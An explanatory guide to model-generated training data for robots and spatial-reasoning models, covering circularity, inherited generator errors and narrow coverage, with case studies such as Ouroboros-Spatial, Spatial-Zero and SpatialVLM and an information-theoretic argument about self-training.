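# Model-generated training data for robots and physical-reasoning models: how to check for circularity, errors and narrowness

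## What generated training data are and why robot builders use them

A policy is the model that chooses a robot's actions. It takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and usually an instruction in words, and it outputs the next movement. Engineers train it on examples, typically recordings of a person steering a robot through a task, but a growing share of the examples now comes from other models. Synthetic data are training data that a physics engine or a learned model produced, rather than recordings of the world. Generated data are synthetic data from a learned model, which can be a language model, a vision-language model (which reads images as well as text) or a video model. The model that produces the data is the generator, and the model that learns from them is the trained model. The trained model may be a policy, or it may only answer questions about a physical scene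 or break a chore into steps, while another system moves the robot.

### Why robot data are scarce

OpenAI trained its GPT-3 language model on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, and in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the total stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens. Robots have no such stock, as Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot*, so someone has to make each recording. The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person works a set of controls and a robot follows. In Potter's illustration, an operator uses a pair of robot arms to pour water from a pitcher into a glass while a computer logs the joint positions and camera images. Each training example pairs the joint positions and camera images at one instant with the movement that came next. The policy, the model that controls the robot, predicts that movement, and training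 reduces the difference between the prediction and the recorded movement.

Each recording requires a robot, a person and time, much of which is spent putting objects back. In *RoboDream* (2026), 50 teleoperated episodes took about two hours because someone had to reset the scene between trials. At that rate of 2.4 minutes per episode, a million episodes would take 40,000 hours. AgiBot World, one of the largest open collections, reached a million trajectories with 100 robots. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data ends up helping.

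The monograph *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) ranks failures and the recoveries that follow them as the most informative physical records and the hardest to obtain. To record failed pours, for example, someone has to let the robot spill liquid on a counter near electronics, dry the counter and repeat the process.

### What synthetic data offer

The plainest argument for generated training data is its low cost. *HuG* (2026), a study of grasping by humanoid robots, produced 600,000 synthetic trajectories in about 700 hours of graphics-processor time, or roughly four seconds each. Success on the real robot rose from 9.2% with 5,000 trajectories to 89.2% with 400,000, then levelled off. Few laboratories could collect that many grasps by teleoperation. The trials used idealised perception, so they tested how well the robot grasps objects but not how well it sees them. Still, the results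 come from 1,080 real trials, and success improved most on unfamiliar objects, from 5% to 90%.

The second reason is that generated data can cover rare and dangerous situations. An engineer can simulate a slip a thousand times without breaking anything. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) say in *GigaBrain-0.7* that they used synthetic data partly to avoid repeating rare or safety-sensitive scenes on physical hardware.

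Variety may matter even more than cost. A "digital cousin" is a generated room that shares only the features of a real room that the task depends on, such as where things stand and how they open. Shanghai AI Laboratory reports experiments in which policies trained across a set of cousins succeeded 90% of the time in the original real room, compared with 25% for policies trained on a single faithful copy. Generated scenes can be inaccurate in many respects and still be useful, provided there are enough different ones.

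### Four kinds of synthetic data

Each kind mixes parts of different origin, and the errors follow the origins.

| Kind | Recorded from the world | Computed by a physics engine | Predicted by a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about images | The image, sometimes depth | Nothing | Question and answer |
| Plans and reasoning traces | Usually an image or clip | Nothing, unless someone runs the plan in simulation | Steps and the reasons for them |
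| Generated video with inferred actions | The first frame, plus robot data for inferring actions | Usually nothing | Later frames and actions |
| Generated scenes and tasks | Sometimes a photo, scan or demonstration | Motion and contact | Layout, objects, their masses, the task, the rule for success |

A question-and-answer record might contain a photograph of a kitchen counter, the question "Is the glass to the left or the right of the pitcher?" and the answer "Left". Ye, Sun and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to create such records from their own footage. Their own data account for 15 million of the 272 million samples. The photograph is real, so any error is in the text. The answer may be false, or the question may have no single answer because there are two glasses on the counter. Where the team had depth measurements or several camera views, it preferred to derive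 spatial answers from the geometry. For plain colour images, it relied on the model's reasoning and then applied rules to remove inconsistent answers.

A plan record pairs a goal and an image with a list of steps: grasp the pitcher's handle, lift, bring the spout over the glass, tilt until the glass is three-quarters full, set the pitcher upright. A reasoning trace adds the reason for each step, such as that the glass must stand upright before anything goes into it. Such text can read well and still contain a step the robot can't carry out, such as picking up the glass with the hand that already holds the pitcher. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of robot data, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that plans written by models can include plausible but physically invalid steps.

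A generated-video record starts from a real photograph and an instruction, such as "pour water into the glass". A video model generates the seconds that follow, in which a robot arm appears to carry out the instruction. The video has no motor commands, which a policy needs for training, so an inverse dynamics model infers the robot's action at each step from the frames before and after, such as a four-degree turn of the wrist. DreamGen, a 2025 system, works this way. The record therefore contains two guesses, the video and the actions inferred from it. The video may show water leaving the pitcher but never filling the glass, and the inferred wrist angle may be wrong even where the video is right.

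Some builders avoid the second guess by keeping a recorded movement and generating only new pictures around it. *RoboDream* reports that, in one setting, policies averaged 30.0% success with real movements and generated images, compared with 36.3% with real images. The generated pictures may also not line up with the recorded movement. If the generator shifts the pitcher's handle by a few centimetres while redrawing the kitchen, the recorded grasp misses it.

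The fourth kind begins as text and code from a language model. The model proposes a chore, picks the objects, writes the program that places them in a simulated kitchen and defines when the chore counts as done. A planner or a trained controller then moves the robot, and the physics engine computes what happens. The resulting data look much like a recording from a real robot. For example, *RoboDojo* (2026), a robot benchmark with a simulated training set, stores 25 frames a second. Each frame includes colour and depth images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the joint positions, the gripper state and the next action.

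A generated simulation can have a hinge in the wrong place, a pitcher that is far too light, or a success rule that checks the water in the glass but ignores the water on the floor. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) reports that 6 of the 155 tasks generated by one such pipeline had faulty decompositions or rewards. The results that Shanghai AI Laboratory collects for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are mixed. In one experiment, an agent built on the model turned videos of robot workspaces into simulated scenes and wrote the control programs; 10 of 18 tasks succeeded in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on real robots. On the Video2World benchmark, the same model recovered object shapes more accurately than any other agent but reached only 10.7% task success, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help.

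### What a physics engine computes and what a learned model predicts

A physics engine is a program that encodes laws of motion and contact. It takes positions, masses, friction coefficients and a motor command, and calculates where everything will be a fraction of a second later. A renderer then draws what a camera would see. In symbols, the next state s′ comes from P(s′ | s, a) and the image o from O(o | s′), where s is the current state of the scene and a is the action. An engineer sets the parameters of P and O or uses a model to estimate them.

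A world model does a similar job, but it learns from data instead of relying on written laws. It predicts the next observations, often as video and often given an action. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, define it by a prediction that, leaving out the reward signal, has the form p(z | h, a). Here z is the future over some stretch of time, h is the history, and a is a planned sequence of actions. They caution that a plausible-looking future does not show that the model has captured the effect of the action. For example, a world model could produce the same realistic-looking pour whether the tilt was gentle or violent.

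An engineer can usually trace a physics engine's error to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting. For example, MuJoCo, a widely used engine, lets solid bodies sink slightly into each other to keep the calculation smooth, so a simulated part may slide into a hole where the real part would jam. An engineer who knows this can check for it. A learned model's error can't be traced to one place because it is spread across all the model's weights, and Shanghai AI Laboratory concludes that measurements on the physical system then become the main check. Learned models also tend to overpredict success when they have seen mostly successful demonstrations.

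Pouring water is difficult for both physics simulators and video models. Ye, Fu and colleagues list liquids among the cases where simulation departs most from reality, and a video model has learned what pouring looks like, but not necessarily how much water moves. Combining a learned model with a physics engine does not remove the problem. If a vision-language model misjudges a pitcher's mass from its appearance, the engine can compute the lift correctly from that mass and still produce wrong data.

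### Inherited error, circularity and narrowness

Suppose a builder wants a household robot to pour water and uses a video model to generate 10,000 videos of pouring. In all of them, the water level in the glass rises a little too slowly for the amount that leaves the pitcher, though a viewer would hardly notice. A policy trained on these videos learns to tilt the pitcher for too long, so the robot overfills the glass in a real kitchen. This is inherited error. The trained model reproduces the generator's mistake because training treats every example as correct.

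The builder uses a vision-language model as a judge to throw out bad pours, but the judge learned about water from much the same videos as the generator did, and it passes the slow filling. The builder then tests the policy inside the video model, where glasses fill slowly, and the policy scores well. Circularity means that the data, filter or test depend on the same model or source, so a shared mistake goes unnoticed. To catch it, the builder needs an external signal, meaning information that does not come from the generator, such as the reading from a kitchen scale under a real glass.

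Suppose the builder corrects the filling speed and all 10,000 pours are right, but they all show a clear glass, a half-full pitcher and a dry counter. The distribution of a dataset is how often each sort of situation occurs in it, and the rare cases form its tail: an opaque mug, a pitcher full to the brim, a glass that starts to tip. A dataset is narrow if it covers fewer situations, actions or wordings than the trained model will meet. Size is a poor measure of this. Support matters more, meaning how often the data contain the situations and actions on which a decision depends. Here the decision is when to stop tilting, and if nearly every video ends with the glass half full, 10,000 pours give almost no support for stopping just below the rim. Repeated training on model output can make the cases in the tail even rarer, which researchers call model collapse.

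### How widely builders use such data in late 2026

Real recordings still supply most of the hours in several recent training datasets. GigaBrain-0.7 was trained on 37,257 hours of movement data, of which 11.2% is world-model output and 3.9% is simulation. The rest comes from real robots, handheld grippers, and first-person video of people at work. *PRIME W0* (2026) describes about 10,000 hours and uses simulation for a tenth of them, covering long or contact-heavy tasks that are expensive to record. *PrimeSim* (2026) uses 1.52 million episodes from 22 types of robot, and real recordings make up 84% of the total time. PrimeSim is a world model, so the simulated data it was trained on can influence any data people later generate with it.

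Other builders rely much more on generated data. Of the roughly 38,100 hours of data used to train Qwen-RobotManip, 24,808 are robot trajectories that its makers synthesised from 1,933 hours of first-person human video, a thirteenfold expansion. A model pretrained only on the 630,000 simulated trajectories of the InternData-A1 dataset matched a model of the same design trained largely on real data. In *GRAIL*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid policies on generated data alone and ran them on a real robot, which climbed stairs and picked up objects. Shanghai AI Laboratory says results like InternData-A1's are strongest where the outcome depends mainly on geometry, as in grasping, and weaker where it depends on contact forces.

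Companies also sell or build tools for generating training data. NVIDIA (2026) offers a set of workflows that a coding agent can run to generate driving scenes, videos of rare events and images of defects. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes an engine for turning one physical task into many simulated worlds.

Some robot builders are betting instead on recording far more of the real world. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) adds up to 45,938 hours of first-person human video to 14,618 robot hours, and Xiaomi pretrained a model on more than 100,000 hours from handheld grippers. Koetsier (2026), in *Here's A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don't Need A Billion Dollars*, reports that the robot maker Figure AI has committed a billion dollars to collecting real-world data. Ye, Fu and colleagues find no settled winner. They report that models pretrained mainly on robot recordings can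 also perform strongly, and that the evidence does not establish that adding more kinds of data is better.

Counts of hours probably understate how much generated material is in use, because they reflect how the movement was produced, not how the attached text was written. Ye, Sun and colleagues had a language model, GLM-5.1, rewrite the task instructions in their data, and people spot-checked the results. A second model cut the robot videos into subtasks and described each one, and people corrected its output where it was unstable. An episode that their table lists under real robots can therefore have an instruction and step labels that no person wrote.

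## Tracing which model produced each part of the data

A real robot recording can include model-written text, as in GigaBrain-0.7, so tagging a whole episode "real" or "synthetic" doesn't show where each part came from. In an origin record, the builder notes who or what supplied each part of an example: the image, question, answer, explanation, filter decision and test item.

### What goes into the record

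If a person or a sensor supplied the part, the entry names the collection and the split. Most collections have a training split and a validation split, which builders hold back for testing. If a model supplied the part, the entry gives the model's exact version, its base model, its developer and the inputs it was given.

The base model and developer matter because related models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For a Llama vision-language model and the Llama text model it appears to build on, the figure was 97%. A builder who used one of these two models to write answers and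 the other to check them would have almost no independent check, even though the record would list two different models.

The record should also list the earlier datasets that each dataset was built from, because test questions can be carried over from them. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open datasets for post-training (the tuning that follows a language model's general training) rework earlier ones, for example by rewording them or having a stronger model answer their questions again. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) reports that two training datasets included the Omni-MATH benchmark directly, with leakage rates of 79.48% and 57.97%. A third dataset, Caco-1.3M, incorporated those two and inherited a leakage rate of 37.95%, which could happen even if its makers never opened Omni-MATH.

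A pipeline treats its examples alike, so one record can cover a batch. Each example then needs only a scene number, a round number and the filter's decision. Rejected examples are worth keeping too, because without them nobody can find out later what the filter removed.

### A worked example

*Ouroboros-Spatial* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models to answer questions about rooms, such as how far apart two objects are or how large the room is. The images come from videos of real rooms. Each room also has a scene record, based on a 3D scan, that lists the room's objects and their labels, positions and sizes. This is the origin record for the smaller of the paper's two models, which started as Qwen3-VL-4B.

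| Part | Who or what supplied it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Images | A camera; 32 evenly spaced frames per room | ScanNet, ScanNet++ or ARKitScenes, training split |
| Scene record | The makers of those three collections | 3D scans and object labels |
| Question | Qwen3-VL-4B, frozen | Frames, scene record, feedback from the previous round |
| Answer | A program that Qwen3-VL-4B wrote | The scene record |
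| Explanation | None | – |
| Filter decision | Qwen3-VL-4B, frozen | Frames, question and answer |
| Difficulty label | The model in training | Its confidence in the correct answer |
| Test item | The VSI-Bench benchmark | The same three collections, validation split |

Reading such a record means looking for names that appear more than once. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote the questions and programs, made the filter decisions, and is also the starting point for the model being trained. The three collections supply both the training rooms and the test rooms. However, the answers are based on measurements that no version of Qwen3-VL made.

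A repeated model name is a reason to worry, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the models are independent. Developers seldom disclose what they trained a model on, so some entries will have to read "unknown". Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. They also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even across developers and architectures, so using the best available model as the checker may make the check less independent.

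### Three forms of circularity

Some models are trained on their own output. When a question has no answer key, builders often label it by majority vote. The model answers the question several times, then trains on the most common answer as the label. This removes random errors, but if the model makes the same mistake nine times out of ten, that mistake becomes the label.

**A judge related to the generator.** In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on each set of answers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini compare the two copies. Each judge tended to favour the copy trained on that judge's answers. The leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate from its related judge exceeds the average of its win rates from both judges.

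| Relation between generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias grew with the share of generated data in the training set, with no clear threshold below which it vanished. It was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics, so a related judge is probably safer for "Is the glass to the left of the pitcher?" than for "Is this a sensible plan?" With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the pair, the bias score was close to zero. These judges were scoring finished models, but a related judge that filters training data can do harm earlier, as with the slowly filling glasses.

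**A test built from the same source as the training data.** Sometimes test items end up in the training data, as with Caco-1.3M. A shared source is harder to notice. Zhao and colleagues never trained their model on a room from the test, but the same projects scanned and labelled both the training rooms and the test rooms. If a project labels armchairs as sofas, a model can learn to do the same from the training rooms and gain points for it in the test rooms.

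### The information argument

There is a general reason to distrust a loop in which a model learns only from itself. Let X be the thing to learn, such as how fast real glasses fill, let D be the training data, and let Z be the trained model. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If training uses nothing but D, then whatever Z holds about X came through D, and the data processing inequality applies:

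I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

The information that D and Z jointly hold about X equals both I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) and I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z). Given D, the model adds nothing about X, so I(X;Z|D) is zero. Since I(X;D|Z) can't be negative, I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;D).

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies this to repeated training. A model Z_t generates data, and the next model Z_{t+1} learns from those data alone. Then I(X;Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X;Z_t), so each round can at best preserve the model's information about X. Generating 10,000 varied pours instead of 100 does not raise this limit, because the random numbers that vary the pours carry no information about water. If the generator also works from an input, such as a photograph of a kitchen, the limit is the combined information in the generator and the photograph.

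An external signal S raises the ceiling:

I(X;Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S|Z_t)

The last term is the information about X that the signal adds to what is already in the model. The reading from the kitchen scale under a real glass is one such signal. Once the model can predict that reading for every pour in the set, the term is zero and the model can learn nothing more from those pours.

Li, Sun and Deng repeatedly retrained a judge model on its own earlier output. The judge's task was to infer what a user wanted and decide whether a reply complied. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though its individual critiques still looked plausible.

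They count frozen judges and fixed teacher models as external signals, which needs care when the frozen model is a copy of the one in training. A copy of the starting model can keep later rounds from drifting, but it adds no new information in the first round because it is identical to the model being trained at that point.

The inequality is also only an upper bound, and training may fall well short of it. Li, Sun and Deng describe their framework as mainly qualitative. It does not predict how many examples a pipeline needs, and they leave open how errors in the signal build up over repeated rounds.

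### Two replies to the argument

The inequality limits what the generated data can contain, but a different model can still learn from the data because it may lack much of the information in the generator. Xie, Zhang and colleagues trained humanoid policies on generated data alone, and those policies climbed real stairs. The inequality therefore doesn't prevent a builder from using generated data to pass knowledge from a large model to a small policy.

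The other reply is that data can contain information that a learner lacks the computing power to extract. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the classical measures of information assume unlimited computing power. They give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at games using only the rules and a simple training procedure, with no human games to learn from. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine everything it learned. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can take from the data into its weights.

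Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule set each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'. The team ran three rules for 48 steps from random starts and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models learned the pattern almost at once, and there was little to learn. Rule 30's output was effectively noise to models of that size, and they learned no structure from it. With rule 54, the error fell slowly and the models learned a lot of structure. The three programs are nearly identical and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation can produce data worth learning from but does not reliably do so. The researchers add that high epiplexity does not guarantee that data will be useful for a particular task.

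For robots, I think this reply holds only as far as the available rules and measurements determine the answer. The rules of chess determine who has won. A 3D scan determines how far the table is from the door, although a model that sees only photographs can't use that distance until a program has calculated it. But somebody has to measure how much a wet glass will slip in a particular rubber gripper, because it can't be computed from a scan or a language model.

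### Replacing measured answers with the model's own

Two experiments test the argument almost directly. In *SpatialEvo*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, write questions about scanned rooms and then answer them from ordinary images. A geometry program checked that each question had a definite answer, computed it from the scan and the camera positions, and rewarded the model for matching it. This training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 31.1 to 46.1. Replacing the computed answers with the model's own majority votes lowered the score from 31.1 to 18.8, with most of the loss on questions about measured geometry. On RealWorldQA, a test of everyday scenes, the version trained on votes scored 68.5 and the version trained on computed answers scored 66.7.

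*Spatial-Zero* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the same swap in a system that builds its own 3D scenes, replacing labels from geometry with the model's labels. These agreed with the geometry 86.7% of the time. Training on them gave an average score of 47.56 over six benchmarks, compared with 50.53 for training on labels from geometry and 47.78 for the untrained model, so errors on roughly one question in eight were enough to erase the gain.

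Both results fit the information argument, which predicts no lasting gain from a model's own labels. The collapse to 18.8 is worse than no gain, probably because training reinforced the model's habitual errors. The model in *SpatialEvo* started from a low score, so its votes were probably wrong much more often than those in *Spatial-Zero*.

### How Ouroboros-Spatial works

Ouroboros-Spatial has a proposer, which writes the training questions, and a solver, which is trained on them. Both start from the same Qwen3-VL model, but only the solver changes.

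1. The proposer receives a room's 32 frames and its scene record. It writes questions, and with each question a program that computes the answer.
2. The program runs on the scene record. If it fails, the question is dropped.
3. The proposer looks at the frames, the question and the answer together, and accepts or rejects the example. It rejects questions that need no looking, such as "How many bathtubs are there in the room?", and answers that are wrong because the scene record is faulty.
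4. The solver trains on the accepted examples for 100 steps of 64 examples each. Its confidence in a correct answer of L tokens is p = exp[(1/L) Σ log P(token)], the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to those tokens. An example counts as easy if p is above 0.9 and hard if p is below 0.1.
5. The proposer's next prompt lists the room's earlier questions with these labels, and tells it to avoid questions similar to the easy or the hard ones.

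Four rounds use 25,600 examples. The scores on VSI-Bench were:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 52.8 | 56.4 | 59.3 | 61.4 | 62.7 |
| 8B | 56.5 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 61.6 | 63.3 |

The difficulty labels account for a small part of this, since the 4B model still reached 61.2 without them. How the questions are written matters more. Zhao and colleagues also trained the 4B model on ViCA-322k, which has mostly the same kind of measured answers from the same three collections but takes its questions from fixed templates. The model reached 57.4 with the same number of examples and 60.4 with all 322,000.

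### Why the loop is not fully closed

The scene record supplies information from outside the model, even though the origin record makes this look like a model teaching itself. The proposer can write a program to find the distance between two objects without knowing the distance, because the program reads their positions from the scan. The solver sees only the frames and has to learn to estimate what the scan measured. Freezing the proposer keeps the question writer and the filter from changing along with the solver, but adds no information about the rooms.

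Other parts of the process are still circular. Kinds of questions that Qwen3-VL never generates will be missing from the data. The filter also has the same visual ability as the untrained solver. If Qwen3-VL misses a chair in a dark corner, it may reject a correct count as an error in the scene record, and the solver then loses an example that would have corrected that mistake. Checking a sample of the rejected questions by hand would show how often this happens. The team inspected discarded questions and confirmed that the filter caught real problems, but did not report how often it rejected questions wrongly.

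A fifth round barely changed the 8B model's score, from 63.31 to 63.36. The solver may have already learned most of what it could from these scene records with this proposer, or the training settings may have limited further gains. Adding newly scanned rooms in the fifth round would help distinguish between these explanations.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the test sharing its source with the training data. On five other spatial benchmarks, the models gained 1.5 and 1.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 and 6.8 on VSI-Bench. Some of that gap is expected because the other benchmarks ask different kinds of questions. But the 4B model's largest gain was on room size, where its score rose from 45.5 to 73.5, compared with 45.9 for people. A model that had only learned the typical room sizes in these collections would also do well on those questions.

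Zhao and colleagues tested for such shortcuts on a version of VSI-Bench designed to remove them. Their models scored 56.4 and 57.0, still above the best proprietary model's 56.0 on the ordinary version, so the models are probably not just guessing typical values. But because the modified version is a variant of the same benchmark, the models could still have an advantage from shared labelling habits.

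### Spatial-Zero: generated scenes with computed answers

Spatial-Zero, from November 2026, uses generated scenes instead of scanned rooms. One model, the proposer, chooses a setting, four to eight objects and a set of multiple-choice questions without answers. A second model, the coder, writes a program that builds the scene in Blender, a 3D graphics package. Fixed geometric rules determine the answers from the objects' positions, and a third model, the solver, must answer the questions from four rendered pictures. All three start as copies of the same model, and all three keep training, whereas the proposer in Ouroboros-Spatial does not.

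The rules discard questions that are ambiguous or that the pictures can't answer. For "Which object is nearest?", the closest object has to be nearer than the next closest by at least 30 centimetres in a room-sized scene, and by at least 10% of the distance. At least a tenth of each object in the question has to be visible. Two people checked 200 accepted questions using only the pictures. They judged 196 answerable, and their answers matched the computed ones on 195 of those.

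The proposer gets the highest reward for questions that the solver answers correctly half the time. In one example, the question in all three rounds was which object was resting on top of a television. The proposer first kept the other objects well away from it, then put a lantern behind and above it, and finally put a spray can against its side. The solver's correct answers fell from seven in eight to four in eight.

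After three rounds, the average over six benchmarks rose from 47.78 to 50.53 for Qwen3.5-4B, from 50.14 to 53.37 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 45.34 to 47.45 for InternVL3.5-8B. This is good evidence for the reply about computation, because the solver improved on tests that include real rooms even though the training used no recorded rooms and every role began with the same knowledge.

The "zero data" in the paper's title means no outside spatial training examples. People still made the 3D objects and surface textures and wrote the geometric rules. The training is not circular because it relies on that work and on Blender, which correctly computes what a camera would see. None of this ensures that the generated rooms are furnished like real ones.

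On VSI-Bench, Spatial-Zero gained about 4 points for both Qwen models, less than Ouroboros-Spatial. On the four other benchmarks that both used, Spatial-Zero gained more, about 3 points on average compared with 1 to 2 for Ouroboros-Spatial. One would expect this pattern if sharing a source with VSI-Bench had helped Ouroboros-Spatial, but the comparison is loose because the base models differ.

Here too, more rounds did not keep helping. In longer runs, the scores of models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters peaked after one, two and three rounds respectively. By the fourth round, all three scores had fallen slightly but were still above where they started. The best number of rounds depends on the model, and a builder has to find it by testing after each round.

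## How a generator's errors enter the data and reach the trained model

Ouroboros-Spatial and Spatial-Zero take their answers from known geometry, either a 3D scan of a real room or the file that describes a generated one. An ordinary photograph comes with neither, so dataset builders who write questions about photographs have to estimate the geometry with models, and the models' mistakes go into the answers.

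### One question through the SpatialVLM pipeline

*SpatialVLM* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a pipeline of vision models to turn 10 million photographs into 2 billion questions and answers about positions, sizes and distances. Others later extended the design. Suppose one photograph shows a kitchen counter, and the pipeline has to answer "How far is the glass from the pitcher?"

1. A classifier discards images that don't show a scene, such as product photos and screenshots.
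2. Detection and captioning models find each object, outline its pixels and describe it in one to six words, for example "tall glass with blue rim".
3. A depth model estimates how many metres each pixel is from the camera, and a program uses these depths to place the outlined pixels in 3D space.
4. Another model finds a level surface, such as the floor or a table top, which fixes the direction of "up".
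5. A program compares the captions. If one could fit two objects, the program makes it more specific or drops it.
6. A program computes the distance, rounds it roughly as a person would and fills in a template, such as "The glass is 50 centimetres from the pitcher."

The pipeline has 38 types of question, each with about 20 wordings. Nobody measures the counter at any point.

The numbers in the following example are invented, but the arithmetic is standard for a simple camera. Let Z be an object's depth in metres, u its horizontal distance in pixels from the centre of the image, and f the camera's focal length in pixels. The object's sideways position is X = uZ/f, and the distance between two objects at the same height is

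d = √[(X₂ − X₁)² + (Z₂ − Z₁)²]

In this example, the focal length is 1,000 pixels. The pitcher is 2.00 m away and 100 pixels left of centre, and the glass is 2.30 m away and 87 pixels right of centre. Their sideways positions are −0.20 m and 0.20 m, so the true distance between them is √(0.40² + 0.30²) = 0.50 m. Each row of the table includes the errors from the rows above it and adds one more.

| Error added | Computed distance |
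|---|---|
| None | 50 cm |
| Pitcher's depth 5% too small, glass's depth 5% too large | 65 cm |
| Focal length guessed as 900 | 68 cm |
| Outline of the glass includes some background, which moves its centre by 10 pixels | 70 cm |

The answer is 40% too large, although no input is off by more than 12%. Most of the error comes from the depths, because the calculation subtracts one from the other. A 5% error at two metres is 10 cm, and the two depths differ by only 30 cm. If both depths were 5% too large, the answer would be only 5% too large.

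Answers to questions without numbers can stay correct despite larger errors. In this example, the pitcher still comes out nearer to the camera than the glass, but the order would reverse if the depth errors were in the opposite direction and reached 7%.

A pipeline can also measure the wrong object or get a distance badly wrong. If a second glass stands by the sink and the caption fits both, the pipeline may compute the distance to the wrong one. Chen and colleagues added step 5 to prevent this, but *SpatialRGPT* (2024), which describes a later pipeline, still lists several similar objects in one image as a source of confusion in SpatialVLM. In *GRAID* (2025), Elmaaroufi, Lai and colleagues judged more than half of 250 answers from a public reimplementation of SpatialVLM to be wrong. One answer they show puts a clock tower and a bus 61 centimetres apart. Errors of a few per cent can't explain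 that, so at least one step probably failed outright.

Chen and colleagues then trained a vision-language model on their data and compared it with the same architecture trained without that data. The model trained on the data answered 75.2% of non-numerical questions correctly, compared with 50.4% for the other model. On questions that asked for a number, its answer fell between half and twice a person's estimate 37.2% of the time, compared with 33.9%. This much smaller gain is consistent with errors in the pipeline distorting distances more than comparisons, though the people's estimates were also rough.

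The trained model did well on objects 1 to 10 metres from the camera, which is also the range where the depth model is reliable. Chen and colleagues conclude that their model inherits the biases of the vision models behind its data. This is plausible, but distances in that range may also be easier for any model to estimate. Repeating the training with a depth model that is reliable over a different range would separate the two explanations.

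### One wrong scene, many wrong answers

In *SpatialReasoner*, Ma, Chou and colleagues (2025) ran an extended pipeline that also estimates which way each object faces. They noticed many factual errors in the automatic labels, particularly where a missing object or a wrong orientation carried through to later steps. For example, if the pipeline takes the side of a bus for its front, it will wrongly answer every question about what is in front of the bus, behind it or to its left.

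One generator error can affect many training examples. SpatialVLM produced an average of 200 questions per photograph, so one bad depth map can spoil about 200 examples. Comparing the answers for consistency would not reveal the error, because they all come from the same faulty reconstruction and will agree with one another.

Ma and colleagues responded by removing cluttered scenes, objects that are hard to outline or orient, and borderline cases. Errors still got through, so they also checked a smaller set of about 1,200 examples by hand. Removing cluttered scenes makes the data more accurate but also narrower, which is a problem for robotics because real kitchen counters are cluttered.

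The team later tested their trained model on 300 questions with human-verified answers to find where it went wrong. The model estimated an object's orientation to within 30 degrees only 35.5% of the time. When it was given the positions and directions and only had to work out an angle, it was within 30 degrees 55.0% of the time. Most of its errors therefore began in reading the image, which was also where the pipeline's labels were weakest. The faulty labels may have contributed, but orientation is also hard to judge from a single picture.

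### Correct measurements, unsuitable questions

A 3D scan removes the need to guess depth, but questions generated from it can still be bad training data. Zhao and colleagues, who built Ouroboros-Spatial, describe two faults in pipelines that generate questions from the scene record without using the pictures the model will see.

In one scanned home, the scene record lists a dishwasher, and a rule-based pipeline generates a question about the length of its longest side, with the answer 88 centimetres. However, the 32 video frames paired with the question show only a dining area and some kitchen cabinets. The answer is correct for the room, so checking it against the scan would reveal no error. But a model can only get it right by guessing the usual size of a dishwasher, and training rewards it for giving a precise figure for something it can't see. Zhao and colleagues describe this as training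 the model to hallucinate. A robot with the same habit might report the position of a glass hidden behind the pitcher.

The other example is a living room with one sofa and two armchairs. The people who labelled the scan put all upholstered seats under "sofa", including one that measures 67 by 57 by 69 centimetres. The pipeline then generates a question about how many sofas there are and gives the answer as three. The measurements are right, but most people wouldn't call an armchair a sofa. A robot that has learned this convention may go to an armchair when someone asks it to clear the sofa.

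The filter in Ouroboros-Spatial, which examines the frames, rejected both questions. Zhao and colleagues give one example of each fault, so it is still unclear how common these faults are in large rule-based datasets.

### Mistakes in plans and written reasoning

When a language model writes a plan or an explanation, there may be no geometry to check. The model can get the effect of an action wrong, for example by advising the robot to tilt a full pitcher quickly so that less water spills. It can also put steps in an impossible order, such as pouring the water and then turning the glass the right way up.

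A correct answer with a wrong reason is harder to spot than a wrong answer. Suppose the generator is asked which object the robot should lift with two hands, and it answers, "The pitcher, because it is made of glass." The pitcher is the right choice, but the reason is that it is full and heavy. A model that learns the stated reason will use two hands for an empty wine glass and one hand for a steel pot full of water.

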